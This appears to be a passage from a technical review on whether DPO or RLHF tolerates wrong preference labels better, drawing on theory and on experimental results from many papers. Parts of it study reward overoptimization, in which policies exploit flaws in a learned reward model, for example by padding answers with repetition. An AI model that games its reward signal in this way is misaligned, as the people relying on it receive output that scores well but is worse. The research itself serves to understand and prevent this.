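$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_w) - \nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y_l)\big]$$

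$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The weight σ(−Δ) is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label. When DPO training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. If the model later gives A an implicit reward 3 points higher than B's, a correct label preferring A has a weight of 0.05, while a flipped label preferring B has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as much.

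This imbalance explains why both methods settle at 0.74 in the earlier example. Once the model's probability for A reaches 0.74, each of the 74 votes for A in every 100 pushes with a weight of 0.26, each of the 26 votes for B pushes back with a weight of 0.74, and they cancel. With a logistic loss the two weights always add up to 1, so as the model becomes more confident in A, each correct label pushes less and each flipped label pushes more. When the model is 90% sure of A, one flipped label offsets nine correct ones. In *PORT*, Zhu and colleagues express the total harm from flipped labels as the average, over all pairs, of the flip probability times the difference between the flipped and the clean gradient.

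The largest weights go to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. Some of these are pairs it hasn't learned yet, and others have wrong labels. The share with wrong labels grows as the model improves. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and the model orders 70% of pairs correctly, with its mistakes independent of the annotators'. Flipped labels then account for 37% of the pairs on which model and label conflict. If the model orders 90% correctly, they account for 69%.

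*Direct Preference Optimization* describes the weight as a safeguard, because the model could degenerate without it, but *ROPO* argues that it may amplify noise. Both can be true, since the weight does not distinguish hard pairs from mislabeled ones. The criticism also applies to reward models, because they use the same weight.

A large loss is also a poor sign of a wrong label until training has nearly finished. *ROPO* calculates how close a DPO model must be to its optimum before a flipped pair is sure to have a larger loss than a clean one. If 30% of labels are flipped and the true preferences are 60%, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their optimal values.

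### What reward models memorize

The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the model reduces its loss by learning a general rule or by memorizing individual pairs. If 1,000 pairs each contrast a complete summary with one that omits the cause of the quarrel, and 260 labels favor the incomplete summary, a model that learns only the rule will prefer the complete summary in all 1,000 pairs. A model that memorizes the pairs will prefer the incomplete summary in the 260 mislabeled ones.

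Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorize individual labels in two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs). For each dataset, they trained a separate small Llama reward model on each of 25 random subsets, chosen so that each pair appeared in 20 of them. A pair's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on the pair gave to its label, minus the average from the other five.

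Much of the models' memorization was of easy pairs, where users strongly preferred one answer. Including such a pair in training made the model much surer of its label, but the strength of users' preferences did little to improve its predictions on unseen pairs. This is consistent with the loss, which keeps falling as the model widens an already large margin between the two answers. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead memorize only subtle or controversial cases.

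The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, where 21 language models wrote the answers, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. In Community, the reward models memorized more pairs from users with less formal education, almost all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment.

The models relied on simple cues for unseen pairs, favoring longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They had to memorize cases where users preferred a brief answer or a refusal. This suggests that the model may store a wrong label favoring a short, bad answer as an exception, which keeps the harm local, while a wrong label favoring a long, bad answer strengthens a rule that the model applies everywhere. That is an inference, because Verhoeven and colleagues did not add wrong labels. They also did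 not train DPO models, so it remains open whether DPO memorizes in the same way.

### How RLHF amplifies the errors that remain

A reward model averages out some isolated labeling mistakes because it learns rules that hold across many pairs. RLHF trains the policy only on the reward model's scores, so those mistakes never reach the policy.

A mistake that survives in the reward model can affect answers beyond the pairs it came from, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highly. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 1 point, all other answers score the same, and the reference model writes the overrated kind 1% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds of writing that kind by $e^{1/\beta}$. Its share rises to 7% at beta 0.5 and to more than 99% at beta 0.1. A low beta hid the effect of random flips in the two-summary example, but here it makes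 the error dominate.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the early systematic account of this process. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized policies against the smaller models. The learned score kept rising. The true score, from the large model, rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

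$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance.

Every label in that experiment was correct, because the large model always marked its own higher-scoring answer as chosen. Overoptimization therefore does not need label errors. Gao and colleagues do offer a simple account of how noise would add to it. If the learned score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain in score that is real equals

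$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When the noise has a quarter of the true score's variance, 80% of the gain is real, and when the variances are equal, half is. Noise of this kind slows progress but cannot make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues infer that the fall they observed must have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution or scores that fail on unusual answers. A learned bias toward long answers would be one such cause, since the errors it produces grow as the policy produces longer answers.

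### How DPO writes errors into the policy

DPO trains directly on the words in the dataset. *PORT* gives the example of two answers about Australia's capital, "Canberra" and "Sydney, as it is the largest city". If an annotator picks the Sydney answer by mistake, DPO makes it more probable relative to the correct answer. Both answers begin "The capital of Australia is", and those words cancel in the loss, so the update favors "Sydney" and everything after it, including the harmless remark about the city's size. In RLHF, the same mistake would change a reward score, and other pairs about factual accuracy might outweigh it before policy training began. A DPO policy also learns from those other pairs, but the wrong label directly affects the probabilities of the words it would use to answer this question.

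DPO can also overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, at seven values of beta. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, closely fitting the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF. With a weak penalty (low beta), most runs peaked within the first quarter of one pass through the data. For DPO, accuracy in predicting preferences was almost unrelated to the quality of the model's answers, so a good fit to the labels did not ensure a good policy. The experiments did not vary the number of wrong labels, so they do not show how much label errors contributed to the overoptimization.

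The paper traces the problem to answers outside the dataset. DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so it does not fix how much probability the policy gives to other answers. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the reference model gives each one a third. The data contains two contradictory labels, one for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B reaches that minimum, but so does one that almost always writes C, which no annotator has seen, as long as A and B remain equally likely.

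This can happen with real training procedures. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, DPO and the related methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

A reward model trained on the same two labels would also have no evidence about C. But RLHF measures the KL penalty on the policy's own answers, so it penalises drift towards C. If the reward model scores all three answers equally, the best policy is the reference model. If it overrates C, the policy writes C more often. RLHF's outcome therefore depends on how accurately the reward model scores unfamiliar answers, while DPO's depends on the probabilities that training happens to give them.

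## Does theory predict that one method tolerates noise better?

Existing theory does not predict that DPO tolerates wrong labels better than RLHF. The best published argument for DPO is about poor answers, not wrong labels. Most theorems that compare the two methods assume correct labels, and those that allow corrupted labels show either the same damage in both methods or an advantage for RLHF.

### DPO and poor answers

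*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* argues that DPO already resists what it calls pointwise noise, meaning low-quality answers such as a film review full of chatter.

The argument borrows from distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for every data distribution within some distance $\eta$ of the observed one. Here the distance is measured from the reference model. If supervised fine-tuning used poor answers, the reference model will write poor answers too, and a good policy lies some way off. The paper therefore looks for the policy with the highest reward inside that radius:

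$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\eta$$

The solution has the same form as the policy DPO looks for, with beta standing in for the radius:

$$\beta^*(\eta) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]}{2\eta}}$$

If the rewards of the reference model's answers have a variance of 1, a radius of 0.5 corresponds to a beta of 1, and a radius of 50 corresponds to a beta of 0.1. A worse reference model requires a larger radius, and therefore a lower beta.

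The experiments fit this account. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, using poor answers at that stage but leaving the DPO data unchanged. When all the fine-tuning answers were poor, a beta of 0.01 gave better results than 0.1. On Anthropic-HH, the best beta fell as they added more rejected answers to the fine-tuning data.

Robustness here means the ability to recover from a bad starting point, and it isn't specific to DPO. The constrained problem is the RLHF objective with its KL penalty rewritten as a limit on KL divergence, so lowering beta should help RLHF in the same way.

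The argument also takes the reward as given, but flipped labels corrupt it. Lowering beta makes the policy follow the learned reward more closely, which helps only where that reward still ranks answers correctly. In the paper's test with 40% of pairs swapped at random, lowering beta did not restore the performance DPO reached with clean labels.

### Dr. DPO and swapped labels

For swapped labels, the paper proposes a modified loss called Dr. DPO. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy's implicit rewards give to a pair's recorded label. DPO minimizes the average of $-\log p$. Dr. DPO adds a setting $\beta'$ and minimizes

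$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}} = -\beta' \log \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[p^{\,1/\beta'}\big]$$

In the gradient, each pair now carries an extra weight proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, so labels to which the model assigns low probability count for less. The paper's example has one clean pair with $\log p = -0.1$ and one swapped pair with $\log p = -1.0$. At $\beta' = 0.1$, their weights are about 2 and 0. When $\beta'$ is very large, the weights are equal and the method reduces to DPO.

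With Dr. DPO's recommended default of $\beta' = 1$, the strength of each pair's push is proportional to $p(1-p)$. In the previous section's example, a flipped label would then push as hard as a correct one, rather than about 20 times as hard as it did under DPO.

The drawback of this protection is that the loss no longer recovers how strong a preference is. Suppose 74% of recorded votes favor summary A of the flatmates' quarrel, and let $p_A$ be the model's probability for A. The average $p$ over the votes is then 0.26 + 0.48$p_A$, which is highest when $p_A$ is 1. Given enough training and a flexible policy, Dr. DPO therefore widens A's lead without limit, and it would do the same for a 51% majority.

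Dr. DPO's formula gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits, although the paper describes the method as optimizing against the worst case. A true worst case would give more weight to pairs with a high loss, many of which are mislabeled. Dr. DPO therefore depends on the model getting most pairs right early in training. If the model first learns a systematic error, such as favoring long answers, the weights will reinforce it.

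In tests on Anthropic-HH with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Dr. DPO predicted preferences more accurately than DPO at every flip rate. As the rate rose from 0 to 40%, Dr. DPO's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 58.8%, nearly as large a drop as DPO's, from 63.6% to 55.2%. With GPT-4 as judge, Dr. DPO's win rate against the dataset's chosen answers rose from 56.7% to 61.7%, while DPO's fell from 54.4% to 49.0%. Dr. DPO's rise is hard to attribute to robustness, since a robust method should at best hold steady. These tests don't compare DPO with RLHF, and the same reweighting could be applied to a reward model's loss.

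### Weak policies and weak reward models

Shi and colleagues do compare the two methods. They ask what happens with unlimited data when a network cannot represent the function it is supposed to learn:

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Which method does better? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | RLHF in some cases, never DPO |
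| No | Yes | DPO in some cases, never RLHF |
| No | No | Either, depending on the models; neither if both can express the same rewards |

If the policy model is weak, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy whose implicit rewards best match the preferences, which uses part of the model's limited capacity on pairs of bad answers that a good policy would rarely write. If the reward model is weak, RLHF loses information when it learns the reward, a step DPO skips.

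Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder than the reward model's. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token's probability has to reflect the value of everything that might follow. That value depends on the reference model as well as the reward. A policy is therefore more likely to be inadequate for its task than a reward model of the same size, which favors RLHF.

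They tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using another model's scores as the true reward and an online version of DPO that gathers new pairs during training. RLHF did better when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model.

These theorems do not cover label errors, because they assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward and are not flipped afterwards. Random flips can produce preferences that no set of scores reproduces, as with the three summaries in the previous section. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how such preferences limit DPO and treats this problem as separate from a policy model that is too weak.

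### How many pairs each method needs

Shi and colleagues also prove a result for limited data. Suppose that $d$ features describe an answer but only $k$ of them affect its reward. For a task with two-token answers, they compare the average squared error in the learned score gaps after $n$ pairs:

$$\text{DPO: at least of order } \frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{reward model: at most of order } \frac{k\log d}{n}$$

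With $d = 1000$ and $k = 10$, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO needs about 14 times as many pairs as a reward model to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors. A reward model can be learned from fewer pairs because 990 of the features don't affect the reward. Those features can still affect a DPO policy, because its probability for the first token also has to account for the second, which mixes the reward with the reference model's probabilities.

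The proof assumes an unusual training method for the reward model, which finds the best fit using at most $k$ features. Choosing 10 features out of 1,000 gives about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations. For a practical alternative that penalizes large coefficients, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. DPO's lower limit applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, or about a million pairs. At that size, the practical reward model's guarantee is about 0.008 and DPO's error is about 0.001, again ignoring constants. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a practical reward model would beat DPO there.

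Small experiments give more direct support. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, reward models learned preferences better than DPO did as data became scarcer.

Earlier bounds by Nika and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues summarize, instead favor DPO for large datasets. In these bounds, the error due to limited data is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for RLHF and $d/(\beta n)$ for DPO. With $d = 1{,}000$ features and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's term is smaller when $n$ exceeds 100,000 pairs. The bounds use a different measure, the reward without the KL penalty, and also assume that no labels are flipped.

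### Corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) analyze RLHF and DPO with corrupted labels in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. They assume that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the log-probabilities of a DPO policy depend on the same features in the same way. Each method then becomes a logistic regression that predicts the label from the difference between the two answers' features.

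If an adversary can inspect the dataset and change up to a share $\alpha$ of the labels, the bound on lost reward for both methods contains a term of order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ that more data does not remove. If the pairs cover every direction in feature space, the error in the estimated weights improves to order $\alpha$.

Random flips at a known rate $\varepsilon$ do less damage, because a corrected loss can account for them. DPO with this correction is called rDPO. The remaining error shrinks as data grows but is larger than with clean labels by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so reaching a given error takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, either method needs 2.8 times as many pairs. If RLHF needs fewer pairs than DPO with clean labels, it would need fewer by the same proportion at every flip rate, which would make it more data-efficient but no more robust.

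Zhou and colleagues do find that RLHF and DPO differ in the coverage they need, meaning how well the dataset must represent the answers a policy might write. In their bounds, poor coverage magnifies the harm from corrupted labels. RLHF needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match, while DPO needs good coverage of every policy it could represent, which is often far more demanding.

RLHF's advantage here comes from a cautious procedure that scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, whereas standard PPO uses the reward model's estimate directly. The results are also upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that DPO loses more reward in practice. Finally, the analysis assumes fixed features, so it leaves out differences in what a reward model and a policy memorize.

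Weng, He and Zhou (2025) tighten some of these results in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*. They assume that each label has a probability $\alpha$ of coming from an arbitrary bad source. They reduce an error term in the guarantee for the direct method in *SquareχPO* (2025) from order $\sqrt{\alpha}$ to order $\alpha$. With 1% of labels corrupted, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring constants. The guarantee still requires that the policy model can represent the best policy and that the data covers the policy used for comparison.

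Unlike DPO's logarithmic loss, SquareχPO's squared error on probabilities limits how much one bad label can contribute. Weng and colleagues show that a logarithmic loss also performs near-optimally under random flips if it replaces the predicted probability $p$ with $(1-2\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$, which requires knowing the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Whether a logarithmic loss can have guarantees under arbitrary corruption remains an open problem in their paper. Standard DPO uses neither the squared error nor this adjustment, so these guarantees do not cover it. They also do not show how DPO compares with RLHF, since Weng and colleagues analyze only direct methods.

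### The effect of short training

Wrong labels may do less harm if training stops early. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes this for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with other functions. It measures how often the trained model misranks the answers in a new pair.

Their theorem covers a simplified task with two kinds of prompt and two possible one-token answers. The correct answer depends on the kind of prompt. Inside the model, the representations of each kind cluster around their own direction. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, and data is plentiful, the error rate stays near zero up to a flip rate just below 50%. As flips increase, the number of pairs required grows at least in proportion to

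$$\frac{1}{c^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

where $c$ measures how tight the clusters are. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 30% multiplies this number by about 6, and a rate of 40% by 25.

Most labels are correct, and every pair has equal weight at the start of training, so the first updates follow the correct labels. If training stops soon afterwards, the model has little chance to memorize the incorrect ones.

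Im and Li tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets about model behavior. One concerned a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and the other concerned a desire to remove safety precautions. The clusters' centers were 18.3 apart for the first dataset and 5.1 apart for the second, and the model stayed accurate at higher flip rates on the first. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the clusters more widely and was more robust on both datasets.

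The theorem gives a reason to expect DPO to withstand random label flips on easy, well-separated preferences. It doesn't show that DPO tolerates noise better than RLHF, because Im and Li do not analyze RLHF, and a reward model trained briefly with the same logistic loss might benefit in the same way. A model that ranks pairs correctly can also still write poorly, as the overoptimization experiments with DPO showed.

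### A claimed advantage for RLHF

Guo (2026) makes a much stronger claim for RLHF in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the actual preference probabilities and those of the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. According to Guo's theorem, DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at least of order $\gamma$, while RLHF's is at most of order $\gamma^2$. If $\gamma = 0.1$, these bounds are 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for RLHF, ignoring constant factors.

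The theorem is about misspecification, but its proof describes a form of label noise in which a share $\gamma$ of the labels are decided by coin toss. Half of those labels are wrong, so $\gamma = 0.4$ corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. At that rate, DPO learns a lead of 1.05 instead of 2.20 in the flatmates example, as calculated earlier.

For RLHF, Guo assumes that the reward model is large enough to represent some reward within order $\gamma^2$ of the true one. In the proof, the reward model then absorbs the error. But training won't necessarily find the true reward just because the model can represent it. Standard reward-model training fits the same corrupted labels as DPO, with the same loss. A network that can represent the true lead of 2.20 can generally also represent a lead of 1.05, which fits those labels better, and extra capacity makes that fit easier.

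To avoid fitting the corrupted labels, the reward model would need something else, such as a known flip rate, a set of clean labels or a restriction that rules out the smaller lead. The theorem assumes none of these, and each could help DPO too. Without such help, the theorem's conclusion conflicts with the proof that RLHF and DPO share an optimum.

The figure for DPO depends on how one measures the shortfall. Under the KL-penalized objective that both methods share, the shortfall equals beta times the policy's KL divergence from the best policy. For small errors in the reward, the shortfall grows with the square of the error, so DPO's would also be of order $\gamma^2$.

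In Guo's simulations with 500 items, RLHF did tolerate noise better than DPO, and its advantage grew with wider reward models. At the greatest width, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.2 cut DPO's average reward from 0.944 to 0.824 and 0.734. RLHF's fell about half as much, from 0.942 to 0.886 and 0.841. However, RLHF's drop in reward slightly less than doubled when $\gamma$ doubled, whereas a drop proportional to $\gamma^2$ would have quadrupled. RLHF may have coped better for another reason, such as its reward model averaging out errors across related items or training ending before the model fitted them.

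## What happens when labels are flipped at random in experiments?

DPO gets worse as more labels are flipped at random, slowly at first and then quickly. When researchers train reward models and DPO policies on the same flipped pairs, the reward models usually degrade less. These comparisons stop before the PPO stage, so they don't show whether the final PPO policy would degrade more or less than the DPO policy.

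### DPO at noise rates from 5% to 50%

Gao and colleagues, who collected the published noise rates of 20–40%, also measured how such rates affect DPO. To control the errors exactly, they replaced human annotators with an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, and counted whichever answer this "gold" model scored higher as the better one. T5-Large, a language model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a conversation.

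They corrupted the gold labels in three ways:

- Random noise flips every pair with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise flips close pairs more often. It picks the better answer with probability $\sigma(g/\gamma)$, where $g$ is the gap between the gold scores and a higher $\gamma$ produces more flips.
- Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each gold score and picks the answer with the higher total, which imitates a flawed reward model.

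They then trained T5-Large with DPO, repeating each experiment with 5 to 10 random seeds, and measured the win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the trained model's answer above the starting model's. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, with a win rate above half. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, the win rate fell below half, so training made the model worse.

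The steeper fall at high noise rates fits the theory that the number of pairs a method needs grows in proportion to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Going from 10% to 20% noise is therefore like losing 44% of the pairs, while going from 40% to 45% is like losing 75%. Win rates also can't exceed 100%, so a model that beats its starting point on nearly every prompt can lose much of its advantage before its win rate falls noticeably.

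The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same rate. This is surprising, because mistakes on near-ties ought to matter less than mistakes on clear cases. But the kinds become more alike at high rates. For the summaries, 20% stochastic noise required a $\gamma$ of 0.9, which flips about 3% of pairs with a gold gap of 3 and 36% of pairs with a gap of 0.5. At 40% noise, $\gamma$ was 3.9 and those figures rise to 32% and 47%, which is close to flipping all pairs at the same rate. The kinds differ more at low rates, but there they all harm DPO less.

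Stronger regularization, which limits what the model can learn, did not protect DPO from flipped labels. Raising beta did not reduce the damage and sometimes made the summaries worse. One likely reason is that a higher beta makes the policy less responsive to score gaps, which noise has already shrunk. Raising dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training, clearly hurt performance.

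Filtering helped against some types of noise. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs on which the gold model was confident that one answer was better. A confidence threshold of 0.8, equivalent to a gold gap of 1.39, removed more than half the pairs but improved results under stochastic and Gaussian noise on both tasks. It did not help against random noise, which flips the labels of clear pairs as often as those of close ones. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that performance fell under every type of noise.

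This test favors filtering because the model that defined the right answers also supplied the confidence scores. Anyone who had such a model could correct the labels instead of filtering them. In practice, a filter has to use estimated confidence, which may reflect the same mistakes the annotators made.

The experiments used only DPO. Gao and colleagues expect similar results for PPO because it optimizes the same objective, but they leave this for others to check.

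### Reward models and DPO on the same flipped pairs

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, ran standard DPO and PPO as baselines for a method that repairs labels. They trained Llama2-7B on about 12,000 pairs from Golden HH, a version of Anthropic-HH with higher-quality answers in place of the original chosen ones. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the pairs at random, with these results:

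| Labels flipped | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.5% | 96.6% |
| 20% | 82.6% | 92.7% |
| 30% | 68.5% | 90.2% |
| 40% | 53.2% | 86.3% |

DPO's score falls by 39 points from the lowest flip rate to the highest, while PPO's falls by 10. At a 40% flip rate, the two methods' scores differ by 33 points, which is too much to be explained by variation between runs (the standard deviations are 2.6 points for DPO and 0.8 for PPO).

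The paper calls both scores "reward accuracy", but they measure different things. The PPO score is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. It doesn't measure the answers that a PPO policy writes, and PPO might still find answers that the reward model overrates. Kong and colleagues describe the DPO score as the rate at which the trained policy's own answers win against the chosen answers in the test set. The table therefore compares a finished DPO policy with the reward model used to train a PPO policy.

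The reward model still ranked 86% of test pairs correctly when 40% of its training labels were wrong. This is evidence against the idea that inconsistent labels ruin RLHF at its first stage.

DPO's score also fell with a different model, phi-2, dropping on Golden HH from 93.2% at 10% flips to 55.0% at 40%. On a harder dataset, OpenAssistant Conversations, phi-2 dropped from 66.9% to 52.4%. The logistic loss alone doesn't explain these drops, because the reward model uses the same loss and held up, while IPO and SLiC use different losses and still fell to 61.6% and 58.6% at 40% flips.

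A more even comparison comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They trained reward models and DPO policies from the same two base models on the same two datasets, and used GPT-5 to judge both. To test a reward model, they had the starting model write 20 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a procedure known as best-of-20 sampling. The percentages below are win rates against the starting model's ordinary answers when the researchers flipped 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels:

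| Base model and task | Reward model with best-of-20 | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, conversation | 80.0 → 78.3 → 69.7 | 85.4 → 80.4 → 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 79.4 → 76.4 → 69.1 | 72.2 → 64.6 → 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, conversation | 63.4 → 55.5 → 43.9 | 75.4 → 68.2 → 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 81.3 → 76.2 → 63.3 | 73.9 → 65.4 → 54.5 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the reward models lost an average of 4.4 points and DPO lost 7.1. With 40% flipped, the average losses were 14.5 and 17.1 points. The reward models lost less in three of the four rows. The exception was Qwen on conversations. There, with 40% flipped, the reward model's picks were worse than the starting model's ordinary answers, while DPO's answers were still better than the starting model's.

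These differences are much smaller than the one in Kong and colleagues' table, which suggests that much of that gap comes from the mismatch in measurement, the dataset or the training settings. In the first row, DPO did better than the reward model when no flips were added and equally well at 40% flips, so its performance dropped more but was never worse than the reward model's.

Best-of-20 is a substitute for PPO that optimizes less strongly. It can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes, which limits the KL divergence from that model to about 2. PPO can move much further, so it could gain more from a good reward model but also do more damage by exploiting a bad one.

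### What accuracy leaves out

Other experiments confirm that reward models still rank most pairs correctly under heavy random noise. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, trained reward models on four public datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy barely changed until they flipped 30–40% of the labels. At 30%, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 84% of their best accuracy. The other, Llama2-7B on Anthropic-HH, kept 79%.

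These percentages understate the loss, because random guessing already gets half of all pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it leaves 66.5%, which is a modest loss, but keeping 79% leaves about 55%, which is not far above chance.

The reward models also became less sure of their rankings as Shen and colleagues flipped more labels. The probabilities that the models gave to the chosen answers clustered around 0.5, as the theory of random flips predicts. On UltraFeedback, the average mismatch between the models' confidence and their accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of labels were flipped. This is a doubtful benefit, because a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has no mismatch but is useless for ranking them.

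When the reward model is less confident, its score gaps are smaller. This makes the KL penalty relatively stronger in PPO, so the policy improves less. A test of ranking accuracy cannot detect this smaller improvement.

### PPO with a quarter of the labels wrong

Researchers have to run the second stage to see what noise does to a finished PPO policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) did this by extending the overoptimization experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the main reward models had 44 million each. In one version, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the reward models' training pairs to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

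PPO overoptimized when it used a single reward model trained on the noisy labels. A KL penalty alone prevented this only at a weight of 0.2, which also held back much of the improvement. Overoptimization was visible in the answers. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, one policy trained on a single reward model named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that it was a major hub.

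Overoptimization also occurs with clean labels, but noise made it easier to produce. In best-of-n tests, Coste and colleagues found it hard to observe within their computing budget until they added wrong labels.

Their remedy was an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same pairs with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, or taking the mean and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

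$$R = \bar r - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that four reward models give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the penalized score is 1 when $\lambda$ is 0.5. If all five give another answer 2.5 points, the mean favors the first answer and the two cautious rules favor the second.

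Either cautious rule, combined with a KL penalty of just 0.01, prevented overoptimization at 25% noise without a noticeable loss of performance. Without the penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Taking the mean was less reliable and failed to prevent overoptimization in the noisy best-of-n tests.

Under PPO, the ensemble's advantage was similar with clean and noisy labels. Policies trained with the disagreement penalty beat those trained on single reward models 60.2% of the time with clean labels and 63.0% with noisy ones, a difference within the reported variation. Noise mattered more in best-of-n sampling, where ensembles improved the final score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

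Disagreement within the ensemble helps explain how the remedy works. When the labels were noisy, the five reward models' scores varied much more from the start. As PPO optimized the mean score, that variance grew about two and a half times, a sign that the policy was finding answers that some of the models overrated. With a disagreement penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%. But all five models learn from the same labels, so a mistake they all pick up produces no disagreement and no penalty.

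Coste and colleagues' results show that PPO can work with a quarter of the labels wrong, and that the usual setup of one reward model and a weak KL penalty is risky. They did not train DPO policies, so their results don't show whether DPO would have done better or worse on the same pairs.

### Repeated rounds of DPO

Recent experiments with DPO include versions that train in several rounds. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds of standard DPO on Llama-3.2-3B as a baseline for their own method. The first round used human preferences from Anthropic-HH. After each round, the policy wrote new answers, a 13-billion-parameter reward model chose between them, and the researchers flipped a fixed share of the resulting labels. The latest policy also became the reference model for the next round. The table gives win rates against the model from before DPO, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge:

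| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

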